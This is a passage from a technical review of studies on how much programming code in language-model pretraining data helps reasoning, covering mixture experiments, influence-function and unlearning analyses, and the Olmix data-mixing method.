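The code model did worse on some other tests. On DuReader, which requires finding the answer to a question in a passage, its F1 score (a measure of overlap with the correct answer) fell from 15.3 to 8.7. Its accuracy on two tests of whether one sentence follows from another fell by 1.2 and 1.6 points.

Petty and colleagues point out that the comparison does not isolate code. The new model trained on about 42 billion tokens and the PanGu models on about 26.5 billion, so it had more training as well as more code. The models also differ in their number of attention heads, optimiser settings and tokenisers, which have vocabularies of 40,000 and 130,000 tokens. This is in effect an additive experiment without a text-only model trained for equally long, and the extra training could explain gains of this size.

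### Better structured output and arithmetic, worse language and facts

Petty and colleagues' own experiment avoids these problems. One of its tests, COGS, requires a model to translate English sentences into a formal description of who did what. In a simplified version, COGS-vf, "A hedgehog ate the cake" becomes roughly eat(agent = hedgehog, theme = cake). The team fine-tuned each model on examples, then tested it on new combinations. The structural part of the test puts familiar phrases in new positions. For instance, a phrase such as "on the mat" might modify a subject when the examples had used it only with objects.

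Code improved accuracy on the structural part of COGS-vf. In the competitive setting, a linear fit to the results gives accuracy 14.7 points higher at 100% code than at 0%. In the additive setting, the corresponding difference was 16.5 points, and the models trained with code also beat text-only models trained on the same total amount of data. On the structural part of the original COGS, every model's accuracy stayed close to zero.

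Petty and colleagues found that the models trained with code had become better at assigning the right role to each word. Code made almost no difference to whether the parentheses in the models' answers balanced, which suggests that it had taught them more than how to write well-formed expressions.

Code also helped with multiple-choice arithmetic, and the effect grew with the number of digits. When code replaced text, accuracy peaked at a code share of 40 to 50% and then tended to fall.

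Other abilities got worse as the share of code rose. The models became less accurate at turning active sentences into passive ones, a test much like COGS except that the output is ordinary English. Accuracy also fell on general knowledge, finding the meaning shared by related words, working out what a speaker implies, and reasoning about imaginary situations. These declines also appeared in the additive setting, so a shortage of text can't fully explain them.

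Petty and colleagues measured the overall effect by fitting a line to the results of each task in BIG-bench, a collection of 204 varied tasks, after removing those about code. They then compared the slopes with those from randomly shuffled data. For multiple-choice tasks in the competitive setting, the real slopes varied more (p = 0.0002) and had a higher upper quartile (p = 0.006), but their average was not significantly different. They describe code as helpful on balance, but their test supports only the narrower conclusion that code clearly helps some tasks and makes results more uneven.

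### Code as a substitute when text runs out

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) studied what a developer should do when there isn't enough text for a planned training run. Two options are to repeat the text or fill the gap with code. They trained models with 4.2 billion parameters on 84 billion tokens, replacing between 0% and 90% of C4 with Python, and used five seeds for each mixture.

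They tested the models on 19 language tasks and rescaled the scores so that they could average across tasks with different measures and random baselines. The two tasks that stood out were bAbI, which has very short stories with questions that require keeping track of people and objects, and WebNLG, which requires turning structured data into sentences. The table shows six of the ten mixtures.

| Share of Python | Average of 19 tasks | Average without bAbI | bAbI | WebNLG | HellaSwag |
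|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 22.1 | 23.4 | 0.0 | 4.8 | 27.8 |
| 10% | 23.7 | 24.4 | 12.5 | 9.5 | 29.4 |
| 30% | 23.1 | 23.5 | 15.8 | 10.5 | 27.0 |
| 50% | 23.8 | 23.8 | 23.2 | 10.4 | 26.3 |
| 70% | 22.0 | 21.8 | 24.3 | 10.0 | 22.6 |
| 90% | 19.3 | 19.1 | 24.6 | 9.2 | 14.7 |

Replacing half of the text with code did not lower the average score, and repeating the text up to about four times did no measurable harm. Muennighoff and colleagues therefore suggest doubling the data with code and then going through it four times. This gives eight times as many tokens, which they expect to be about as useful as that much new data.

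The most striking result for the dispute about reasoning is the jump in the bAbI score from 0 to 12.5. The researchers suggest that code teaches models to keep track of a changing state over long passages. However, every text-only run scored exactly zero, which may also mean that those models failed to answer in the expected form. Most of the other scores barely moved. Without bAbI, the average rose by one point at 10% code and was almost back to its starting value at 30%, with standard errors of 0.7 to 1.8 points.

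A second set of runs shows how much the effect of adding code depends on the text it replaces. These models had 2.8 billion parameters, and their text came from one of two web collections, C4 or OSCAR. C4 was filtered to remove code, whereas OSCAR probably contains some.

| Share of Python | bAbI, with C4 | bAbI, with OSCAR | Average of 19 tasks, with C4 | Average of 19 tasks, with OSCAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
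| 0% | 0.0 | 15.5 | 20.9 | 19.4 |
| 10% | 4.6 | 16.6 | 21.6 | 18.5 |
| 20% | 14.2 | 17.2 | 21.4 | 19.0 |
| 50% | 15.1 | 15.9 | 19.9 | 17.8 |

With OSCAR, the model scored 15.5 on bAbI without added Python, and no OSCAR mixture with Python matched the average score without it. The code already present in ordinary web pages may therefore provide much of the benefit. This is only one possible explanation, because OSCAR also differs from C4 in other ways. Each mixture with Python was trained only once, so differences of about a point may be noise.

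These experiments also show why the choice of target metric matters. Muennighoff and colleagues stopped using loss to compare the mixtures because each model best predicts the kind of text it trained on most. The model trained on 90% Python had the lowest loss on Python and the highest on C4, and no one could have predicted the jump in bAbI scores from either figure.

### The best share when code replaces text

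In the largest study of code shares, *To Code, or Not to Code?* (2025), Aryabumi, Su and colleagues at the AI company Cohere trained 64 models. In one experiment, they trained models with 470 million parameters on 200 billion tokens, of which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% were code. The text came from SlimPajama with GitHub and StackExchange removed, and the code covered 25 programming languages and various markup formats.

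Average accuracy on 11 tests that the paper groups as natural language reasoning was highest at 25% code, where it was 3.4% better in relative terms than with no code. That is a gain of 1.7 points if the text-only model scored about 49, as a text-only model trained for twice as long did. Accuracy held up until 75% code and then fell quickly, ending 18.3% below the text-only model at 100% code. Answers to factual questions got worse as soon as code was added, by 3.4% at 25% code and 31% at 75%.

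The study tried no shares between 0% and 25%, so the best share could be well below 25%. "Reasoning" also has a broad meaning here. The 11 tests include HellaSwag, COPA, school science questions and yes-or-no questions about passages, and none involves mathematics or a long chain of steps. Liu and colleagues used many similar tests in the experiments where web text alone did as well as DoReMi's mixture.

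### Order, the final stage and the quality of code

Aryabumi and colleagues also varied when code appeared in training. They trained four 470-million-parameter models on 400 billion tokens each, then on another 40 billion in a final stage they call cooldown, a kind of mid-training. The data for this stage was 20% code, and the rest was high-quality text, mathematics and examples of instructions. The table shows average scores before and after cooldown.

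| First 400 billion tokens | Share of code | Reasoning, before and after | Factual questions, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0% | 49.0, 54.1 | 9.5, 11.1 |
| Half code throughout | 50% | 51.8, 53.2 | 8.1, 11.1 |
| Half code, then 10% code | 30% | 53.0, 54.9 | 9.9, 10.9 |
| All code, then 10% code | 55% | 53.3, 52.1 | 9.5, 10.3 |

Before the final stage, the two models that began with a lot of code and then trained mostly on text were about 4 points ahead of the text-only model on reasoning. These are the gains of 8.2% and 8.8% for which the study is best known. (Some other percentages in the paper disagree with its published scores, so the figures here use the scores.)

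The final stage removed most of that lead. The text-only model gained 5.1 points, overtook two of the three models with code, and finished 0.8 points behind the best one. It tied for first on factual questions. Its training data by then included 8 billion tokens of code, or 1.8% of the 440 billion total. A small amount of code near the end of training therefore came close to matching 30% code throughout the run, at least on these tests.

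It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the code, since the final stage also included mathematics, instructions and better text. Aryabumi and colleagues tested a final stage without code only on the model that had started with half code. That stage did not improve reasoning, while the one with code improved it by 3.6%. But this model had already trained on plenty of code, and the text-only model might have responded differently.

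The final stage also changed the ranking a good deal. The model that began with pure code went from the best reasoning score to the worst. If a short extra stage can reverse the order, differences of one or two points between single runs are weak evidence of which recipe is better.

Aryabumi and colleagues also asked a language model to choose between pairs of answers to 200 open-ended requests unrelated to code. The best recipe with code won 37.7% of its comparisons with the text-only model and lost 33.7%. With 200 requests, the standard error of that difference is about 6 points, so the 4-point lead could easily be chance. The 6.6-point lead before the final stage is not much stronger evidence.

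Among the 470-million-parameter models, the one trained with code at every stage, including the last, did best on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, but it solved only 4.1% of the problems.

The team repeated the recipes with 2.8 billion parameters and found that the trends held, but the percentages they give for this size only compare recipes that include code. Training on a lot of code early and then mostly on text was 6 to 7% better on language tasks than using half code throughout. This supports that order of training, but it doesn't show how much the larger model gains from having code at all.

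Code quality mattered more than the other variations. When Aryabumi and colleagues trained models only on code, replacing 10% of it with synthetic Python problems that had formally verified solutions improved reasoning by 9% and programming by 45%. Replacing 15% with related material, such as StackExchange threads and GitHub issues, improved reasoning by 6.3% but made programming worse. Some of that reasoning gain may come from the English in this material, since a model trained only on code sees very little prose. In the more realistic recipe, where training ends mostly on text, the synthetic problems improved reasoning by only about 2%.

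### Does the advantage survive later training?

People rarely use a model straight after pretraining. Developers first fine-tune it on examples of good answers and often apply reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct or preferred answers. An advantage from code in pretraining could disappear or grow during these stages.

Ma and colleagues fine-tuned their models on instructions, some of which involved code. The two 2.6-billion-parameter models below both had code in their fine-tuning data, but only one had code in its pretraining data.

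| Test | Pretrained on text | Pretrained on text and code |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 40.9 | 40.9 |
| JEC-QA | 26.1 | 27.1 |
| ScienceQA | 43.4 | 41.9 |
| E-KAR | 28.7 | 27.2 |
| CosQA | 48.2 | 52.5 |
| MBPP (similarity to correct code) | 5.6 | 24.9 |

The code model kept its advantage on programming and widened it on MBPP. On general reasoning, it kept a one-point lead on legal questions but fell behind on science and analogies. The order of the instructions mattered about as much as the pretraining data. When the ratio of text to code in the instructions stayed constant, the code model scored 43.8 on ScienceQA and 28.7 on E-KAR, level with the text model, but only 31.8 on logic. None of these runs shows a consistent advantage in general reasoning, and the original comparison was too loosely controlled to establish one.

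A newer experiment, reported in *The Magic Correlations* (Fan, Paparas and colleagues, 2026), starts from much higher shares of code. The team trained models with 240 million and 1 billion parameters on 12 billion and 52 billion tokens, using mixtures with 25%, 35% or 45% code, and then fine-tuned each model on a standard set of instructions.

More code went with lower accuracy on common-sense tests. The correlation was −0.86 for the smaller models before fine-tuning and −0.78 afterwards. For the larger models it was −0.98 before fine-tuning. On science questions, more code went with higher accuracy for the larger models after fine-tuning, with a correlation of 0.73. Among the common-sense tests, accuracy fell with more code on HellaSwag, which depends on everyday physical situations, but rose slightly for the larger models on a test of social situations.

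This design can't isolate the effect of code either. As the share of code rose from 25% to 45%, the share of web text fell from 65% to 25%, and the share of curated sources such as Wikipedia and scientific papers rose from 10% to 30%. The loss in common sense may come from having less web text, and the gain in science from having more papers. The experiment also included no model trained without code. The correlations measure how regular each trend was across nine mixtures, but not how many points a model gained or lost.

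The best evidence that an advantage from code can last comes from mathematics. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports several ways of further training a general model with 1.3 billion parameters. Some runs used 400 billion tokens of either code or general text, followed by 150 billion tokens of mathematics. Others used mathematics alone, or code and mathematics mixed in a single stage.

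| Further training | GSM8K | MATH | BBH | GSM8K, solved with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics only | 20.5 | 13.1 | 32.5 | 11.4 |
| General text, then mathematics | 19.1 | 14.4 | 32.7 | 14.3 |
| Code, then mathematics | 21.9 | 15.3 | 35.3 | 17.4 |
| Code and mathematics mixed | 17.6 | 12.1 | 35.6 | 19.7 |

After the same mathematics training, the model first trained on code beat the one first trained on general text by 2.8 points on GSM8K, 0.9 on MATH and 2.6 on BBH. The advantage from code therefore lasted through a long stage of training on other data. But mixing the same amounts of code and mathematics gave the worst results on both GSM8K and MATH when the model had to work without Python. The DeepSeek team suggests that a model this small may be unable to absorb both at once. The effect depends on the order of the data, so a single list of fixed weights can't capture it.

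None of these experiments applies reinforcement learning to models pretrained on different shares of code. The closest results concern other parts of the pretraining data. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) trained a model with 1 billion parameters from scratch, either on 50 billion tokens or on the same mixture plus 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics and reasoning. The extra data substantially increased the model's gain from reinforcement learning on MATH, while increasing the model to 4 billion parameters mainly raised its score before reinforcement learning. If code has the same effect as mathematical text, testing models before reinforcement learning would underestimate code's value, but nobody has shown that it does.

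Pretraining data can also shape the effects of reinforcement learning through the format of answers. *Echo Chamber* (2025) pretrained models on different mixtures containing several kinds of worked solutions, then applied reinforcement learning on mathematical questions. Each model came to answer mostly in one style from its pretraining data, and its performance rose sharply as it did so. A mixture rich in code might therefore help by supplying a useful format. Format can also cause problems. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on code alone helped an instruction-tuned model on most tests in other domains, but made a base model's answers so rigid in format that the scoring program often couldn't extract them.

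### Why the studies disagree

Some of the conflict comes from the choice of tasks. Aryabumi and colleagues call code critical for performance well beyond programming, while Petty and colleagues report losses on linguistic and factual tasks. Both found that factual knowledge suffers when code replaces text, but they found gains on different tests. Across the studies, the clearest improvements are on formal output, arithmetic, tracking a changing state and solving problems with programs. These gains will hardly affect an average dominated by HellaSwag and similar tests.

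The range of code shares tested explains more of the difference between results. Going from no code to 10% or 25% is a different change from going from 25% to 45%, and Fan and colleagues tested only the latter. They found that performance on common-sense tasks got worse. Muennighoff and colleagues also saw HellaSwag scores fall as the share rose from 10% to 50%. These results are compatible with the first few percent of code helping slightly and further increases doing growing harm on tasks that depend on ordinary prose.

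There is little evidence on how the effect of code changes with model size. In Muennighoff and colleagues' experiments with C4, the average score of models with 2.8 billion parameters fell below the text-only score at 40% code. For models with 4.2 billion parameters, it was 0.1 points below at 20% code, recovered, and stayed below only from 70%. This may mean that larger models can train on a higher share of code before their scores drop, but the larger models also trained on more tokens. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, the correlation between code and accuracy on MNLI, a test of inference between sentences, changed from 0.12 at 240 million parameters to −0.68 at 1 billion. Results from small models may therefore not predict even the direction of the effect in larger ones.

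Code quality probably matters too, though no study has trained the same models on the different code collections used in these studies. *Not All Code Is Equal* (2026) fine-tuned models on programs grouped by complexity, measured by lines of code or by the number of independent paths through the program. Reasoning improved most at intermediate complexity, and code did not always beat ordinary text. A 10% share of code could therefore affect reasoning quite differently in two datasets. Because these were fine-tuning experiments, the best level of complexity for pretraining may differ.

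### What a mixture with 2% code would give up

DoReMi's best-known mixture gives GitHub 1.8% of the weight. None of the experiments on code shares used a mixture close to that, so the points lost by including so little code have to be estimated by interpolation. The simplest assumption is that scores change linearly between 0% and the next share tested. In Aryabumi and colleagues' results, 2% code would then bring 2/25 of the gain at 25%, or about 0.1 of the 1.7 points.

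| Experiment and test | Score without code | Best tested share | Score at that share | Estimated shortfall at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aryabumi and colleagues, reasoning | about 49 | 25% | about 50.7 | 1.5 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues, 4.2B with C4, 19 tasks | 22.1 | 50% | 23.8 | 1.4 |
| The same without bAbI | 23.4 | 10% | 24.4 | 0.8 |
| bAbI alone | 0.0 | 90% | 24.6 | 22.1 |
| 2.8B with OSCAR, 19 tasks | 19.4 | 0% | 19.4 | 0.2 |

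A model trained with 2% code would lose at most about 1.5 points on broad averages, and it would score about 0.3 points higher on factual questions than it would with 25% code. The loss could be much larger on a few abilities. Petty and colleagues' fitted line for the structural part of COGS-vf implies that a model would score about 13 points lower with 2% code than with 90%, the highest share they tested.

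The straight line is a guess, and the shortfall is smaller if the first few billion tokens of code bring most of the benefit. The text-only model is consistent with this, since it saw 1.8% code in its final stage and finished only 0.8 points behind on reasoning. The C4 runs with 2.8 billion parameters are evidence against it for bAbI, where the score rose from 4.6 at 10% code to 14.2 at 20%.

Even a precise curve wouldn't show how much using DoReMi lowers reasoning scores. The Pile's default mixture had 4.3% GitHub, not 25%, so DoReMi removed only 2.5 percentage points. On the straight line for Aryabumi and colleagues' reasoning tests, that cut corresponds to a loss of less than 0.2 points. The larger estimates describe what a developer might gain by using far more code than The Pile's default mixture.

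The text in these experiments is also unusually free of code. C4's filters removed code, and Aryabumi and colleagues removed GitHub and StackExchange from SlimPajama. DoReMi's mixture keeps some StackExchange, and its web pages probably contain code too, so a GitHub weight of 1.8% understates how much code the model is trained on. If the OSCAR results are a guide, adding more code might improve the bAbI score only slightly and the average score not at all.

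However, DoReMi also moved weight from scientific papers and generated mathematics to web text, and an experiment that varies code alone would miss any joint effect of these changes. Its main model had 8 billion parameters, nearly twice as many as the largest model in the experiments on code shares. If code mainly helps with longer chains of reasoning that smaller models can't manage, the estimates from those experiments are too low.

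## Attribution and perturbation studies of why code might help

If code improves reasoning, it matters which of its properties is responsible, because other text might share that property. Petty and colleagues name several candidates: programs have a strict syntax, tools catch many of their errors, each statement has a definite effect, and the same names recur in new combinations. Other researchers suggest that models learn explicit procedures from programs, or learn to keep track of variables across long stretches of text.

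### Altering the code

Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, altered specific properties of code and fine-tuned models on each altered version. They used 120,000 programming instructions, with answers in ten languages generated by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, and 120,000 general instructions without code. Their models came from five families and had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The main alterations were:

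| Alteration | What it does |
|---|---|
| Whitespace removal | Deletes all spaces and indentation |
| Renaming | Replaces meaningful variable names with labels such as var_1 |
| Keyword replacement | Swaps words such as "if" for nonsense or foreign words |
| Comment changes | Deletes, shuffles or improves the comments, or makes them absurd |
| Imaginary language | Keeps the program's logic but invents all the syntax |
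| Pseudocode or flowchart | Keeps the logic but drops the details of the language |
| Plain-language steps | Describes the program as a numbered list in English |

In Waheed and colleagues' study, changes to the structure of code lowered scores more than changes to names, keywords and comments, especially in mathematics and programming. But the structural changes included rewriting code as pseudocode, flowcharts and plain-language steps, which had very different effects. Outside code generation, pseudocode and flowcharts often matched or beat the original code, while plain-language steps generally did worst. The average for structural changes is therefore a poor measure of how much exact syntax matters. Shorter versions often did as well as full programs, and misleading comments did little damage.

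The results apply only to fine-tuning. The models had almost certainly trained on a lot of code already, and a flowchart may help only a model that knows how programs work. The benefit of code over ordinary instructions was also modest outside technical tasks. For each starting model, the team compared no fine-tuning, code only, general text only, and an equal mix. One of the two options with code came first on 64% of general language tasks, compared with the 50% expected by chance, and on 86% of tasks in mathematics and code understanding.

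### Tracing answers to training documents

Influence functions address pretraining more directly. They estimate how a model's answer would change if one training document had counted slightly more. The exact way to find out would be to retrain the model for every document, so researchers approximate the result from the finished model:

influence of document x = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ is the model's parameters, L is the loss on the document, and f is the loss on the answer. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the whole training loss, and measures how sharply that loss curves as the parameters change.

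Suppose a model has one parameter, the document's gradient is 2 and H is 4. Giving the document a little extra weight ε moves the parameter by −0.5ε. If the gradient of the answer's loss is 3, that loss falls by 1.5ε, so the document makes the answer more likely. If the gradient is −3, the same document makes the answer less likely.

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to two Cohere models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. It ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions per model. The reasoning questions involved two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line or simple linear equations.

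StackExchange appeared 50 times as often among the 50 most helpful documents for reasoning as in the training data for the smaller model, and 62 times as often for the larger one. Other code appeared about twice as often as expected among the top 5,000 to 50,000 documents for reasoning, but half as often as expected for factual questions.

However, code was over-represented to a similar degree among the documents that most reduced the probability of the models' answers. Counting documents at each end of the ranking doesn't show whether code's total effect is positive. Code and StackExchange also ranked highly for control questions that look like reasoning problems but require no reasoning, such as one that states a line's slope and then asks for it. Part of code's influence may therefore be on the format or topic of the answers.

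The content of the influential documents is better evidence. Documents that show how to calculate a slope, in code or mathematics, were among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. The team found seven distinct documents of this kind that used code and 13 that used equations. The answers almost never appeared in the top 500 documents for reasoning questions, but they did for 55% of factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger.

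Documents also tended to have similar influence on different slope questions. In the smaller model, the average correlation between slope questions was 0.32, compared with 0.05 between slope questions and their controls. These results suggest that the models learned a general procedure for slopes and could learn it from mathematical text as well as from code. The evidence is weaker for linear equations, where Ruis and colleagues think superficial similarities explain most of the correlation.

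The method ignores the attention layers, which combine information from different positions in a text, and it estimates the effect of small changes to single documents. Adding up these estimates may not predict the effect of a much larger change, such as replacing half of the code with web text. The study also covered only problems that the models already solved at least 80% of the time.

### Making a model forget code

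Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Impact of Pretraining Data on Large Language Models*, removed the influence of whole collections of text from Meta's open model Llama-2-7B. Their method reverses training on the target text, adjusting the parameters to make that text less probable. Whenever the model gets worse at predicting other text, they retrain it on other text until it recovers. They stop when the model predicts the target text as poorly as the original model predicts a scrambled version of it.

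Researchers made a model forget each of 48 collections of training data and tested the results on 31 benchmarks. Forgetting GitHub caused larger-than-average declines in 14 abilities, as did forgetting shell scripts alone, compared with 16 for books. Losing code damaged reading comprehension and inference as well as programming. The kind of code also mattered, since advanced mathematics depended strongly on GitHub, StackExchange and graph algorithms, but hardly at all on SQL or R.

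Unlike influence functions, unlearning can detect abilities that depend on many documents together. But unlearning data may damage a model more than never training on it would. A model that had never trained on GitHub would still predict real code better than scrambled code, so the stopping rule probably lets unlearning continue too long. In a test of the method, unlearning Wikipedia's mathematics articles raised perplexity from 5.6 to 28.1 on mathematics and from 5.5 to 10.6 on physics. The increase on physics could reflect a real connection between the subjects or unintended damage.

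Even perfect unlearning would not show how much code a mixture should include. It estimates what a model loses without code, but doesn't account for the benefit of other data that a developer could use instead.

### Comparing released models

*Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) compares existing models with versions trained further on code. In each test, the model is given the contents of seven boxes and up to 12 changes, such as moving a map from one box to another, and must state the final contents. The problems are in ordinary English.

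The 13-billion- and 70-billion-parameter code versions of Llama 2 and DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter code model did consistently better than their non-code counterparts on boxes whose contents had changed. Gains were small for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and for Google's Gemma. Further training on mathematics helped little. For example, Llemma, a 34-billion-parameter mathematics model built on Code Llama, scored 47.9% on the changed boxes, compared with Code Llama's 45.5%.

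Code Llama had received 500 billion extra tokens, and DeepSeek's code model 2 trillion, so the comparison can't separate the effect of code from that of more training. The small gains from mathematics make it less likely that extra training on any data would be enough. But the mathematical datasets were smaller, in one case by a factor of about 100, and the larger ones were used on models that had already trained on code. Kim and colleagues acknowledge these problems with the mathematics comparison.

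*CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) tested a broader set of models and reached a different conclusion. It gave 35 models seven experiments from cognitive psychology, such as choosing between two options with unknown payoffs or deciding when to stop inflating a virtual balloon. The study used a regression to predict performance from each model's size, amount of training data and whether its training included code. Size had a clear positive effect, but code had no substantial positive effect.

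The regression also showed no substantial effect of the amount of training data. Coda-Forno and colleagues note that larger models tend to train on more data, so the effects of size and data are hard to separate. Models trained with and without code also differ in architecture, data filtering and fine-tuning, and companies often keep these details secret. Petty and colleagues add that comparing models only by whether they were trained on code doesn't show how much code a model needs. The two studies are compatible, since there is little reason to expect practice at tracking variables to improve decisions in the balloon task.

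### Separating programs from explanations

StackExchange threads mix code with English explanations, whereas most GitHub files are programs. *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2026; not the team that studied unlearning) separated these two kinds of data in pretraining. Its "code" domain contains standalone programs with the comments removed, and another domain contains code mixed with language, such as notebooks and question-and-answer pages.

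They trained models from scratch on a 10-trillion-token corpus, with and without the standalone programs. The version without these programs kept the mixed material and increased every remaining domain in proportion to fill the gap. The table shows four of the models. Two are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The averages are calculated from the published scores on seven or eight mathematics tests.

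| Model | Average with code | Average without code | MATH-500, with and without | OlympiadBench, with and without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 24.1 | 25.4 | 22.8, 25.6 | 4.2, 0.6 |
| 5 billion parameters | 42.5 | 43.9 | 38.0, 45.4 | 15.6, 12.9 |
| 16 experts | 30.4 | 31.3 | 24.0, 27.0 | 14.2, 10.8 |
| 32 experts | 33.8 | 35.9 | 26.4, 33.6 | 10.2, 9.3 |

Removing standalone programs improved average mathematics scores by 1 to 2 points. This suggests that such programs don't aid reasoning in general, but it doesn't establish that they interfere with mathematics, because the models trained without them also saw more mathematical text, which could explain the gain. The results for individual tests are inconsistent. The paper reports that including code lowered OlympiadBench scores by 47% in its main model, but all four models in the table did better on that test with code.

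Removing mathematics had a much larger effect, lowering the averages by 13 to 16 points. Zhao, Fang and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found benefits from code partly because they counted markup and explanatory material as code. Aryabumi and colleagues, for instance, included markup formats. A mixing method can weight programs and explanations differently only if they are in separate domains.

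### Which explanations fit

The results with pseudocode suggest that models don't need the exact syntax of a programming language, though some regular structure does seem to help. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained small models on sequences of balanced brackets before teaching them to retrieve an item from a list. Accuracy rose from 10% to 98%. In the same experiments, shuffling the artificial sequences removed the benefit, although the models still saw the same symbols.

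Explicit procedures are the best explanation for the slope results, since formulas and programs were both influential. This explanation may still fit the poor performance of plain-language steps in the fine-tuning experiments. Those steps described how a program works, with instructions such as defining a function, but did not work through a problem, so they may teach less than a solved example.

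The idea that code teaches models to keep track of changes fits the box experiment and the gains Muennighoff and colleagues found on bAbI. It is harder to tell whether code also helps by teaching long-range dependencies. Making a model forget GitHub data hurt its performance on long texts, but GitHub files differ from other text in many ways besides length. In the fine-tuning experiments, shortened programs often worked as well as the originals, so length alone seems unimportant at that stage.

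Cleaner text could explain why code beats unfiltered web pages, but none of these experiments compares code with equally clean prose. Zhao, Fang and colleagues filtered every domain for quality and found no general benefit from standalone programs, as we would expect if earlier gains came from replacing poor text. However, their definition of code could also explain this result.

### Whether other text could replace code

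For mathematics, the best substitute for code may be more structured mathematical text. Zhao, Fang and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish code from ordinary text, then used it to find mathematical documents with a code-like structure. They replaced part of their mathematical data with these documents, keeping the total fixed. Scores rose by 23% on MATH and 30% on College Math, in relative terms, but fell by 6% on the easier GSM8K and by about 1% on programming. The selected documents were also much longer than the problems in the MATH collection and contained more steps, so the gain may not come from their layout.

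Artificial data may supply some of the same benefits. In larger experiments, with models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues trained models on about 2 million tokens of simple tasks, such as removing duplicates from a list, before ordinary pretraining. The models then needed only 55% of the usual data to reach the same loss when pretrained on web text, and 67% when pretrained on documented code. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) used patterns generated by simple local rules as the first stage of training. It reports better scores on GSM8K and a set of BIG-bench tasks than with no first stage or with a first stage on natural language. Neither baseline shows whether real code would have worked equally well.

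Developers can also add worked reasoning to pretraining, but it can't simply replace everything else in the mixture. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*, trained small models on individual facts and on chains that combine them. Some facts never appeared in a chain during training. Models trained on both facts and chains did better on problems that required combining those facts than models trained on only one of the two. Longer chains generally called for a larger share of individual facts.

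A low weight on GitHub may therefore do little harm to mathematical reasoning if the mixture contains plenty of mathematical text and explained solutions. It could still weaken the ability to track changes, since there is less evidence that other data can replace code there. DoReMi's best-known mixture and RegMix's mixture sharply cut StackExchange and ArXiv, the likely substitutes for code, along with code itself.

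## Experiments that put code, mathematics and reasoning tasks into the objective

The targets of DoReMi and RegMix contain no programming or mathematics problems, and both methods reduce the share of code. In the largest experiment that added such problems to the target, code's share of the tokens rose from 2% to between 19% and 28%. It is less clear whether the share rose because code improves reasoning or only because code improves programming.

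*Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) describes that experiment. The Allen Institute for AI developed Olmix while building its open model Olmo 3. Mayee Chen led both this work and the *Aioli* study.

### How OlmixBase chooses a mixture

The core method, OlmixBase, follows the same plan as RegMix but with a different target and two extra constraints:

1. Draw at least 3(m + 1) random mixtures, where m is the number of domains. For 24 domains, that means 75 mixtures.
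2. Train a proxy model with 30 million parameters on each mixture, for 3 billion tokens.
3. Measure each proxy's bits-per-byte (BPB) on the correct answers to 52 tasks in mathematics, programming and question answering. For mathematics and programming, the correct answer is a full solution written by a person.
4. For each task i, fit the formula fᵢ(p) = cᵢ + exp(Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ pⱼ), where pⱼ is the weight of domain j.
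5. Find the mixture that minimises

(1/52) Σᵢ fᵢ(p) + λ · KL(p, p₀), subject to pⱼ ≤ kNⱼ/R for every domain j

The formula in step 4 is the exponential law of Ye and colleagues, adapted to predict the loss on a task, so Aᵢⱼ is negative if domain j helps with task i. In step 5, KL(p, p₀) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the mixture p is from the natural distribution p₀. The penalty strength λ is 0.05. Nⱼ is the number of tokens available in domain j, R is the length of the planned run, and k is the largest number of passes allowed over any domain.

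Averaging 52 tasks with different best domains keeps this law from putting as much weight as possible on a single domain. The average is also convex, so it has no false minima and a standard solver can find the best mixture exactly.

The formula, unlike DoReMi's update, credits a domain for improving predictions on other domains, for example if Python files help a proxy model predict the solutions to algebra problems.

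The penalty discourages large departures from the natural distribution. If all code counts as one domain, raising its weight from 2.2% to 18.7% adds about 0.25 to the divergence, and so about 0.0125 to the objective. The increase improves the objective only if it lowers the predicted average BPB by more than that.

### Which design choices mattered

Chen and colleagues tested each choice by training models with a billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Most of these tests used one web collection, DCLM, divided into 24 topics.

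Chen and colleagues trained proxies and billion-parameter models on the same mixtures and compared the rankings by average BPB. The rank correlation was only 0.73 for proxies with 1 million parameters, but about 0.89 or higher from 15 million upwards. They also checked RegMix's public code and found that its proxies, nominally 1 million parameters, were closer to 15 million, which would explain the apparent contradiction between the two papers. The difference matches the roughly 13 million embedding parameters that RegMix leaves out of its count.

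The most accurate formula depended on the size of the swarm. With 25 proxies, a version of BiMix best predicted the results of new mixtures. With 75 or more, the exponential formula was consistently the most accurate, while LightGBM needed more than the 118 proxies available. Studies that used swarms of different sizes could therefore find different formulas to be best.

Fitting a separate formula for each task also helped:

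| What each formula predicts | BPB of the resulting 1B model | Correlation between predicted and actual BPB |
|---|---|---|
| One task | 0.765 | 0.983 |
| The average of a family (mathematics, code or question answering) | 0.777 | 0.958 |
| The average of all 52 tasks | 0.774 | 0.866 |

The improvement from 0.774 to 0.765 is just over 1%. Different tasks plausibly respond to different domains, and a single formula for the average would hide those differences.

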